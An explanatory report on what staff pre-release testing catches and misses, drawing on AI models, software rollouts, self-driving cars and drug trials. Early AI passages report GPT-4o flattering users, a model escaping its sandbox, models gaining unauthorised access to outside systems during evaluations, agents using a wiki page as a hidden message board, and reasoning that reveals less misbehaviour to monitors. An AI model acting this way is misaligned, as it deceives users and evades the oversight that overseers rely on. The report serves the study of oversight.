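On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The updated model flattered users heavily, praising their bad ideas and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that its laboratory tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each model before launch had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

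Those testers had been more concerned about the change in tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that might have supported their concerns. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The ordinary users in the trial represented the public much better than a few experts did, but the trial's results were misleading because people tend to like flattery. Choosing more representative users does not correct for this if the company measures only whether they are pleased.

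A longer trial with more varied users might have exposed Bing's behaviour before launch. It would probably not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o, because OpenAI already had the relevant warning but no rule that gave it enough weight. The company has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the metrics look good. But in June 2026 its on-call staff overruled another warning, about the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in.

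The public record probably makes overruled warnings look rarer than they are. Companies find it less embarrassing to admit that they missed a problem than that they saw it and went ahead. Outsiders usually learn about an internal warning only if the company mentions it or somebody leaks it, whereas a failure that nobody noticed becomes public as soon as customers encounter it.

### How many failures went unseen

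Companies wrote most of this evidence about themselves. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn mainly from public documents, contains 13 incidents involving Mythos Preview, while Anthropic counted a few dozen in internal use. The collection includes every incident described in enough detail, so outsiders can examine only some of what the company saw. It also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to catch.

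A company that publishes embarrassing incidents deserves some trust, since it could have stayed silent. But an account of a model escaping its sandbox also shows how capable the model is, which can serve as advertising. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not share its report on the long-running model from its official account because it worried that people would see the report as self-promotional hype. Companies also don't always control what becomes public. OpenAI committed to publishing its framework for reporting misalignment only after outsiders revealed, in September 2026, that its agents had been using a German wiki page as a message board.

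A company can miss incidents in its own records even when it is trying to find them all. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling files for METR. They contained a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Software scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude, which found the same four cases and no others as severe.

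All four cases happened in evaluations, not staff use. But the company found the fourth only because an outside organisation was about to look at the files, which suggests that any count based on searching logs may miss cases. The wider search is reassuring, although it relied on the company's own model to recognise misconduct by closely related models. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview has also been tested less than readers might have assumed. Three days after publishing its assessment of the model's alignment risk, Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed only one key component of the monitoring system.

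A company could estimate how many incidents it has missed by comparing two ways of finding them, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and recapture animals to estimate a population. Suppose employees report a incidents, automated monitoring finds b, and m of them appear on both lists. If the two methods work independently, the total number of incidents N is roughly

N ≈ ab/m

If employees reported 20 incidents, monitoring found 30, and 15 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40. The company would have seen 35 of these and missed about five. The real number of misses would probably be higher, because people and software tend to miss the same subtle failures. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes staff reports and monitoring results separately and does not give the overlap, so outsiders can't make even this rough estimate.

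It is also hard to tell how much staff use contributed, because neither company had a comparison group. The final Mythos Preview behaved better than the versions that staff first used, but the worst incidents came before some of Anthropic's most effective training changes. Anthropic made some changes in response to the incidents, but the model might have improved even if staff had never used it. To separate these effects, a company could give some randomly chosen staff a model after a day of checks, and give the rest the same model after a month of long laboratory tests and any resulting fixes. It could then compare how many serious incidents each group encountered.

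Incident counts may become harder to interpret as models change. Much of today's monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write as they work. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations, Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. If staff report fewer incidents with the next model, the company will need other evidence to tell whether the model is safer or its faults are just harder to see.

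## What internal testing has caught and missed in software

Software companies have let staff use new releases first for much longer than AI companies have, and a few have measured what they find at each stage of a release.

The practice gets its name largely from Microsoft. According to Coding Horror's *The Ultimate Dogfooding Story*, Microsoft manager Paul Maritz sent a 1988 email titled "Eating our own Dogfood" that challenged the test manager of a networking product to get more employees to use it. GeekWire reports that Maritz credits the phrase to a sales executive, Jim Harris, who used to ask after presentations whether the dogs would eat the dog food. Harris was presumably asking whether customers would want the product, and employees' use is only partial evidence of that.

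### From staff to a share of customers

Large software companies now release a new version to a series of groups, often called rings. Employees come first, then outsiders who have volunteered to try early versions, then a random share of ordinary customers, and finally everyone. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe typical rings at Microsoft:

| Ring | Users | Usual length | Condition for moving on |
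|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and staff volunteers) | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | The feature works, and no bug worsens a key quality measure by more than about 10% |
| Internal (other staff) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | No such bug, and no fall in use |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature does its job and harms nothing else |
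| Production (ordinary customers) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The benefits outweigh any losses |

Within each ring, some randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The company compares crashes, loading times and other measures between the two groups. Without a comparison group, it can reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more, because use varies so much from day to day. If an important measure gets much worse, the system can automatically stop the rollout.

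The size of a ring limits what it can reveal. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16σ² / (Δμ)²

where μ is the average of the measure, σ is its standard deviation and Δ is the relative change that the company wants to detect. Because Δ is squared, detecting a 1% change takes 100 times as many users as detecting a 10% change. Staff can therefore reveal that a new version crashes far more often than the old one, but not that it is slightly worse. Rare problems are also hard to detect. If something normally goes wrong for one user in 10,000, the company needs about 160,000 users in each group to notice that the rate has doubled.

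Xia and colleagues studied hundreds of Microsoft Office rollouts from 2018. In the two staff rings, 35% of rollouts significantly changed at least one measure that Microsoft wanted to protect, such as the crash rate. Most of these changes were between 10% and 50%, and 79% of the affected rollouts were detected within three days. Among volunteers and customers, about 30% of rollouts still changed such a measure, mostly by less than 10%.

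This is good evidence that a week of staff use catches large faults but misses many small ones. However, the figures do not follow the same features from ring to ring, and some of the changes may have been improvements, while others were probably due to chance. If a rollout had ten independent measures, the study's threshold would flag nearly 10% of harmless rollouts.

The comparison can also show where users' comments mislead. In 2017, volunteers trying a new default layout for Word on Android mostly said they liked it. Engagement rose among people who edited documents but fell among those who only read them, and the editors made up only about 30% of users. The volunteers who commented had probably been the active users. The Word team redesigned the feature.

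### How closely volunteers resemble customers

Volunteers can differ from ordinary users almost as much as staff do. In 2010, more than 30,000 testers of Mozilla's Firefox browser answered a survey. *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010) reports that 96% were male, more than 75% were under 35 and 71% rated their technical skills as advanced. Mozilla called the sample "far from representative". Only about 7% of testers replied, and those who did may have been unusual even among testers.

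These differences can hide faults. *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels* (Mujahid, Costa and Castelluccio, 2024) describes a network bug that made Firefox stop responding. Both early versions had the bug, but it affected so few of their users that Mozilla overlooked it until the general release. Users of the earliest version also tend to have more powerful computers, so a crash that mainly affects old machines may look unimportant.

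A larger study, *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018), found a closer match between testers and ordinary users. It compared about 77,000 installations of ESET's security software by testers with 499,000 by ordinary users. The two groups had similar processors, memory and operating systems, and all but 52 of the ordinary users had the same combination of these features as at least one tester. Their countries were very different. Iran supplied 16% of ordinary users and 3% of testers, and the most common country among testers was Mexico.

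ESET's result is encouraging for a company that can attract tens of thousands of volunteers and is mainly concerned about hardware. It is less reassuring about faults that depend on language or local custom, and the study covered only the English version of the software. Employees can't cover as wide a range of hardware, because even a large workforce has far fewer people and many of them use computers the company bought.

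A company that knows how its volunteers differ from its customers can try to correct for the difference statistically. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a Windows feature for a random set of computers when other users had already chosen to turn it on, which allowed a test of such corrections. In the randomised trial, the feature reduced the chance of a certain event by 43%. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tried to recover that figure from the volunteers, adjusting for hardware and habits, but their best methods gave 54%. They did recover the true effect on a second, more general measure of performance.

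An adjustment can correct only for differences that somebody recorded, so it can get the direction right and the size wrong. It can also get the direction wrong. Milli (2021) compared randomised experiments on online platforms with estimates based on users who had chosen a setting themselves. In all but one case, the estimates had the opposite sign from the experimental results. A random sample of customers is therefore still useful after staff and volunteers have finished testing.

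A company also has to decide when it has tested enough. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose counting the defects that testers have reported exactly once. If s defects have one report each, out of n reports in all, they estimate the chance that the next user will meet an undiscovered defect as

s/n

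With 1,000 reports and 20 defects reported only once, the estimate is 2%. It uses defects reported once because testers nearly missed them and so have probably missed others like them. On average the estimate is slightly too high, which is the safer error, but any single estimate can be too low. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it reached or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time.

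The method treats each report as if it came from a randomly chosen future user of the product. If all the reports come from staff, it estimates the chance that the next employee will run into a new problem. It also gives a misplaced button the same weight as a lost photograph.

### Google Buzz and the contacts of colleagues

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, in February 2010. Buzz automatically gave each user a list of people to follow, based on whom they contacted most. These lists were public by default, according to TechRadar, so a stranger could see some of the people a user wrote to. A CircleID commentator quoted the researcher Evgeny Morozov's warning that the Iranian or Chinese government could use Buzz to find political activists' unknown connections.

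Google had tested the product on its own staff of about 20,000. That was probably enough people, since a harm that affected one in 10,000 of them at random would have had about an 86% chance of appearing at least once. The test fell short because of whom those employees wrote to.

An engineer who tries Buzz at work mostly exchanges messages with other engineers. If Buzz shows that she often writes to the person at the next desk, her colleagues learn nothing new. An ordinary Gmail user's frequent contacts might include a divorce lawyer, a psychiatrist or a journalist's confidential source. The software does the same thing for both users, but the list harms someone only if it reveals a relationship that others didn't know about. In the earlier formula for harm rates, the trial gave almost no weight to the group at risk.

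Some employees surely had private contacts too, and Google may have received objections that never became public. But a longer trial with the same people would mostly have produced more lists of colleagues. Automatic comparison would not have helped much either, because Buzz could expose someone without crashing or slowing down. Ready-made lists might even have increased use, which a company would normally count as success.

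Google had a better test group in its Trusted Tester programme, which gives friends and relatives of staff early access, but eWeek reports that it did not run Buzz through the programme. These people are not a random sample, but they write to landlords and former partners as well as to colleagues, so somebody would probably have complained. Gizmodo's *Google Admits Buzz Testing Sucked and They Are “Very, Very Sorry”* reports that the product manager, Todd Jackson, conceded that feedback from 20,000 employees was not the same as use by the public. After the launch, engineers worked over a holiday weekend to make users approve the people on their lists, according to Tech Support News (2010). This protected later users, but not those whose lists had already been seen.

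### The deleted files in Windows

Microsoft released a Windows 10 update on October 2, 2018, and stopped it within days because some users' files had disappeared. Unlike the Buzz problem, this one had shown up in testing. Several outside volunteers had reported it months earlier through the Feedback Hub, Microsoft's tool for such reports, according to BetaNews' *Windows Insiders reported the Windows 10 file deletion problem to Microsoft months ago*.

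Windows lets people move folders such as Documents to another drive, and after the previous update some who had done so complained about empty duplicate folders. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that the fault came from code added to remove these duplicates. Combined with another change, the code deleted the old folders even if they still contained files. Someone who had moved Documents to a second drive but left photographs in the original folder could lose them.

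Accounts of why Microsoft missed the warning differ. BetaNews suggested that the reports were lost among other feedback or attracted too few votes from other users. Fortune (2018) similarly reported that nobody flagged the problem because it seemed to affect few people. According to a later Windows Central article based on unnamed sources, *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft*, engineers read the reports but mistook them for a different, harmless problem.

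For two years, Microsoft had received a few reports a month from people who thought an update had deleted their files. Engineers found that Windows had signed these people in to a temporary account, and that their files were safe in their usual one. Microsoft added a message explaining this and considered the matter closed. The volunteers who really had lost files described the same symptom, and the engineers assumed the cause was the same.

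This account is more convincing than noise alone because it explains why even engineers who saw the reports did not act. It also reveals a weakness in counting defects that testers have reported only once. If engineers file a new fault under an old name, it never enters the count.

Microsoft's own staff could easily have missed the file loss, even though people who work on Windows run the latest internal versions on their own computers, a practice Microsoft calls "self-host". Only 0.01% of installations led to reports of lost files. At that rate, a workforce of 5,000 would more likely than not have seen no cases, even if its members moved folders as often as customers do. Microsoft also skipped the last ring of volunteer testers before release, Neowin reports. Using it might have produced more reports, but the earlier reports would have been enough to find the problem if someone had investigated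 them.

The gradual release worked better than the reporting system. Only people who manually checked for updates could get the new version, and Microsoft paused the rollout after two days, but could not guarantee that it would recover the files of people already affected.

Microsoft then let volunteers rate the severity of a problem when they report it. This should help when a serious report has few votes, but it would do less about a wrong diagnosis, since the engineers already knew that users believed their files were gone. Microsoft could have required someone to find the supposedly missing files before closing any such report, which would have taken little work with only a few reports a month. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, OpenAI understood that some testers were uneasy and released the update anyway.

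### The CrowdStrike update that skipped its staff

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. The company updates Falcon in two ways, and at the time only one kind of update went to employees first.

The first kind of update, Sensor Content, changes the program itself. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these updates undergo automated and manual tests, then go to CrowdStrike's employees, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind, Rapid Response Content, consists of data the program uses to look for new threats. CrowdStrike checked these files with an automatic validator and then sent them to customers without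 first trying them on its own staff or a small group of customers. Staying a version behind did not give customers control over these files.

The company treated the files differently because a two-week trial would have delayed its response to attackers. It also regarded them as configuration, not code, and four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. On July 19, a bug in the validator let a faulty file through. When Falcon loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but businesses were still restoring their computers days later.

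Testing the file on employees' computers first would almost certainly have caught the crash, which did not depend on an unusual customer or a rare task. One Windows computer running the current version would have been enough, whether it was an employee's or a spare machine in a laboratory. An hour's delay for testing would still have let the company respond to new attacks on the same day.

Staff use had already missed part of the problem. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 input fields that a new template defined and what another part of the program supplied. The template had reached customers in February in a normal release that had passed through all the usual stages, including use by staff. The mismatch did no damage until a file that arrived in July triggered it. Employees can run a faulty program for months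 without trouble if nothing they do triggers the fault.

CrowdStrike promised to release such files gradually from then on, starting with a small group of computers. Microsoft says its cloud service, Azure, aims to put configuration changes through the same stages as code. AI companies face a similar choice, because a model's standing instructions, its safeguards and the tools it may use can all change after release. A company that tries each new model on staff for weeks could still send one of these changes straight to the public.

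### Repeatable faults and variable models

The CrowdStrike file was easy to test because it crashed any suitable computer that loaded it. Once engineers knew which folders to set up, they could also reproduce the Windows fault, change the code and check that the files survived. A language model, by contrast, may respond differently when a user repeats or rewords a request.

Suppose an agent ignores a restriction in 5% of attempts at a task. An engineer changes its training, repeats the task 20 times and sees no failure. Even if the change did nothing, the engineer had a 36% chance of that result. The engineer would need 59 attempts without a failure to bring that chance below 5%, and those attempts would cover only one task. If the fault also depends on what the user said an hour earlier, the engineer may never recreate the conditions in which an employee saw it.

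Random comparison still works for models because chance affects the old and new versions alike, but it takes more sessions, and somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. A computer can record its own crashes, but a person who gets a flattering answer may rate it highly instead of reporting it. Xia and colleagues warned in 2019 that software that learns from its users is harder to test thoroughly in-house.

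Harm from both ordinary software and AI can be hard to undo, though AI agents may make it harder. Software companies can usually restore the old version, which is enough to fix a slow menu or a broken button. But restoring the old version did not recover deleted files or hide the contacts that Google Buzz had exposed. An AI company can withdraw a model just as quickly, but by then an agent may have sent hundreds of messages and changed other people's records, each of which may need a different repair.

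## What employee testing has caught and missed in self-driving cars

Companies that develop self-driving cars also test them on their own staff first, in three roles. Some employees use a partly automated car for everyday journeys, much as an engineer uses an unreleased chatbot. Others are paid safety operators, who sit behind the wheel for a whole shift and take over when the software fails. A third group rides as passengers in cars with no driver. The first two groups are supposed to prevent accidents, while passengers can do little except report on the ride.

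### Google's commuters

Google later told the Senate Commerce Committee that between 2011 and 2013 it worked mainly on automated driving for highways. By autumn 2012 it thought the software was good enough for people outside the development team. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published by Waymo, the company that the project became, describes the trial that followed. Volunteers, all Google employees, drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched on the automation. They signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew that cameras were filming them. According to Business Insider, Google also warned that it would take the system away from anyone the cameras caught breaking the rules.

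The employees who volunteered to test Google's autopilot feature all said their commute had become less stressful and tiring, and one woman now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But films of the drives showed one employee turning around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone, and another asleep at about 55 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, called the findings "pretty scary" and said drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* reports that a couple of days after the nap, the company decided to work only on cars that never need a person to step in. It also wanted a car that could carry people who can't drive.

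The design Waymo gave up relied on an alert to get the driver to take back control. Waymo cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond. At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and more than a quarter of a mile in 17.

A trial using only employees could reveal this fault because people quickly come to trust a machine that works, whether or not they are engineers. The trial could also be small, because a habit that one driver in ten falls into has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once among 30 drivers. Google's employees knew that the system was unfinished, had promised to watch the road and were on camera. All of this should have made them more careful than customers, so their lapses were strong evidence that customers would lapse too. If they had all behaved perfectly,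 Google would have learned much less, because they might have been careful only because they were on camera.

The same problem soon appeared among the public. Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot crashed in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause of both crashes. Its 2019 report on a later death in Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, refers to both.

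Google would probably have missed the fault if it had relied on its volunteers' opinions instead of the films, just as OpenAI was misled by users who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Google published a written account in October 2015 but didn't show the films publicly until October 2017. Until then, other companies and their customers lacked the most vivid evidence.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

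Uber's self-driving division tested its cars on public roads with paid operators. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and unhurt.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also had no way to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

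The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. By the end of that second it was too late to avoid Herzberg, and Uber had programmed the system not to use emergency braking if it would only make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

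An ordinary Volvo of the same model would probably have performed better than Uber's test car. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its standard braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber solved both problems in the nine months before it resumed testing.

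Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made inattention more likely. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the less often an automated system fails, the worse people get at watching it. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and the other to take notes. Uber then made note-taking easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Doing both jobs sometimes required the operator to look away from the road.

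Uber also filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company found 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Google had changed the design of its car after seeing similar behaviour on film. Uber mostly treated the behaviour as misconduct by individuals and kept a design that depended on operators' attention.

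Uber also made little use of what its operators knew about pedestrians. Operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies, but it did not build that knowledge into the software's predictions. The NTSB attributed such failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management.

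The cars' record on this route may have looked reassuring, because they had driven it about 50,000 times. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, that makes 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, even a perfect record would be compatible with a death rate of one per 187,000 miles, more than 400 times the average for American traffic. So many uneventful laps were enough to make an operator stop watching, even though they were very weak evidence that the car was safe enough.

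When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. New cameras sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software could now account for people crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. Any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

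### Who was held responsible

In March 2019, the prosecutor in Yavapai County, Arizona, found no basis for charging Uber with a crime and gave no further explanation. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the case had gone to her office because neighbouring Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The NTSB had concluded that she was looking at her own phone. She had told its investigators she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this. If her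 lawyers were right, she was distracted by a tool she needed for work, but because she pleaded guilty, no jury ruled on their account.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds it inexplicable that the agency described the loss of vigilance as it did and still put the operator first. He has a point, because if most people's attention fades after dozens of laps, Uber would have faced much the same risk with a different operator. But watching a television show on a phone, which Uber's rules clearly forbade, is different from letting one's attention drift.

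Uber decided how the car would brake, how many people would sit in it and whether anybody would check the recordings. Vasquez could control little besides her own attention, yet she was the only one convicted. This doesn't prove that prosecutors favoured Uber, since a crime is generally easier to prove from what one person did in the last few seconds than from decisions managers made months earlier. Uber did face some consequences: it settled quickly with Herzberg's family, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state. But a company can save money by leaving a single worker as the last safeguard, and that worker may be the one prosecuted if the safeguard fails.

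An AI company creates a similar job when it asks an engineer to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day. The engineer could keep approving actions after they stopped checking them, so an approval would not be evidence that they had reviewed the action.

### The disputed crash of Hans von Ohain

Hans von Ohain, who recruited engineers for Tesla, resembled Google's commuters more than a safety operator. Like many Tesla employees, he received Full Self-Driving free. The software, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, was still under development and cost customers $10,000. He died on May 16, 2022, when his Model 3 left a mountain road near Denver, hit a tree and caught fire.

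The Washington Post's *Tesla worker killed in fiery crash may be first ‘Full Self-Driving’ fatality* (2024) relied heavily on Erik Rossiter, a friend of von Ohain's who survived the crash. Rossiter told emergency responders that von Ohain had been using an "auto-drive feature" and that the car "just ran straight off the road". He also said the software had made the car swerve repeatedly earlier that day, and von Ohain had to pull it back on course. The police found no skid marks, which their lead investigator thought was consistent with driver assistance. They closed the case without establishing whether the software had played a part.

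Both men had been drinking, and von Ohain's blood alcohol was more than three times the legal limit. Gizmodo reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to the article by claiming, without offering evidence, that von Ohain had never downloaded Full Self-Driving. In May 2024 von Ohain's widow, Nora Bass, sued Tesla, alleging that Autopilot, the company's simpler system, had prevented him from steering back onto the road.

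*Tesla Says Drunk Driving, Not Autopilot, Caused Fatal Crash* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla asked the court to throw out the suit in March 2026. Tesla had not been able to inspect the car's data recorder until September 2025. According to *Hans Von Ohain Killed in Crash By Driving Drunk, Argues Tesla*, the data show that Autopilot was switched off ten minutes before the crash and that the car was going 88 mph, 48 over the limit. Tesla also told the court that the family's lawyers had dropped their claim that Autopilot was defective.

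The recorder data make it unlikely that any software was driving when the car left the road, although this account of the data comes from Tesla's motion. It conflicts with Tesla's earlier report to regulators that a driver-assistance feature was in use at least 30 seconds before the impact, but Tesla had learned of the crash through a complaint, not from the car. Musk's claim also conflicts with Bass's statement that her husband used Full Self-Driving on nearly every drive, and with Rossiter's description of the journey out.

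The crash is therefore poor evidence about the software, but von Ohain's attitude to its faults matters for how much a company can learn from its staff. When the car swerved, he told Rossiter that it happened every now and then. Bass found the system too stressful to use herself, but said that she and her husband knew "the technology had to learn" and were willing to take part. Employees who believe in a product may put up with faults that would make a customer complain or stop using it. Von Ohain also used the system while driving with their baby, who could not consent to taking part.

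### Employees as passengers

Nobody in a driverless car has to stay alert, so it avoids the problem that Google found and Uber neglected. Companies commonly let only their employees ride before they open a service or extend it to a new city or type of road.

| Service | Employees ride without a driver | Public rides begin |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco | November 2021 | February 2022 |
| Zoox, car with no steering wheel | February 2023, near its California headquarters | September 2025, Las Vegas |
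| Waymo, freeways | January 2024, Phoenix | November 2025, Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area |
| Waymo, Miami | November 2025 | January 2026 |

Waymo's employee testing took about two months in Miami, where it was adding a city to a service that already worked elsewhere, and 22 months for freeways, where a rare mistake at high speed could kill someone. It makes sense to base the length of testing on how new and severe the risk is, rather than on a standard number of weeks.

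The published criteria for moving beyond employee testing are vague. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Waymo's safety researchers list the kinds of evidence the company considers before a release, including tests of collision avoidance and predictions of crash risk, but they don't publish a score that a new city must reach. Musk was even vaguer about one new version of Full Self-Driving, writing that employees would get it first and others "as confidence grows". California also requires a driverless service to get permits from two state agencies before it can charge the public for rides.

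Employees represent the public better as passengers in self-driving cars than as chatbot users, at least for crash risk. The chance of hitting a cyclist depends on the street, the weather and the traffic, and hardly at all on who is in the back seat. The main gap is in where and when employees travel. A trip from the office to a restaurant doesn't test how the car behaves outside a primary school at three in the afternoon. Employees are also less likely than customers to be drunk, leave a door open or need help getting out.

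Passengers can also miss a serious fault because the ride feels smooth. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software. The evidence came from cameras on the buses. An employee or customer looking at a phone in the back seat might have noticed nothing.

Other faults appear only in unusual situations, which employees may not encounter in months of riding. Axios' *Future of Mobility* describes a Waymo car in Austin that got stuck because it was trying to do two things at once while circumstances changed. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Axios that machine learning performs worst in new and highly uncertain situations.

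### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, as Cruise had designed it to do after such a crash. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

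Cruise had been carrying the public for well over a year by then. When it recalled the software on 950 cars, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even a very long employee stage would almost certainly have missed the fault. If employees had first ridden 100,000 miles, the chance of seeing such a crash would have been between 0.1% and 1%.

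Engineers could still have looked for this failure before an accident by asking what the car should do after hitting a person, then testing their answer on a closed track with a dummy under the car. As with the CrowdStrike file, a deliberate test of one dangerous case could have revealed more than months of ordinary use by staff.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. In those meetings, Cruise's representatives tried to play a video of the whole event but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. This time there was no operator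 to prosecute, and the company itself was punished, though for misleading investigators and not for the woman's injuries.

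## What first human trials catch and miss in medicine

Before anyone takes a new drug, its developer has to decide how much to give, how long to wait between participants, and what would make it stop the trial. Two trials that badly injured healthy volunteers show how much these decisions matter.

### The phases of a drug trial

Drug developers usually test a new drug on people in three phases before they ask for approval. Phase 1 involves a few dozen people, most of them healthy. Phase 2 tries the drug on patients, often a few hundred, to see whether it helps and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Doctors and regulators keep collecting reports of harm after the drug goes on sale.

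Phase 1 volunteers take the drug in small groups. The first group gets a single small dose and each later one gets more. Other groups then take the drug every day for a week or two. Researchers measure how long the drug stays in the blood, what it does to the body and which side effects people can tolerate. They can't learn whether it cures anything, because the volunteers aren't ill, and the researchers have too few people to find rare harms. If 48 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 16, according to the statistical rule of three.

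Healthy people are quicker to recruit than patients, and using them spares patients from a short study at doses too low to help them, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Like Ellen Roche, these volunteers are paid but have nothing to gain medically. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* notes that little is known about the cumulative risk to people who join one trial after another. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) recommends insuring every healthy volunteer and calls for a public debate on whether riskier trials should pay more.

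Developers choose the first human dose mainly from animal tests. They look for the highest dose that does animals no observable harm, convert it to a human equivalent and start well below that. In its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), the European Medicines Agency also asks them to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug begins to have its intended effect.

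### How often volunteers come to harm

Most volunteers come to little harm. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2015) pooled 394 phase 1 trials, none of them for cancer drugs, that Pfizer ran at its own sites in Belgium, Singapore and the United States. Penn Today reports that the trials had 11,028 participants but only 4,620 different people, because some joined more than once. About 64% of participants had at least one adverse event, most often a headache or drowsiness, and 85% of the events were mild. Thirty-four participants (0.31%) had a serious event, such as one that put them in hospital, but no drug caused a death or lasting disability. The drug caused 11 of the serious events and a study procedure caused seven. The other 16 were unrelated to either, and four of them were in people on a placebo.

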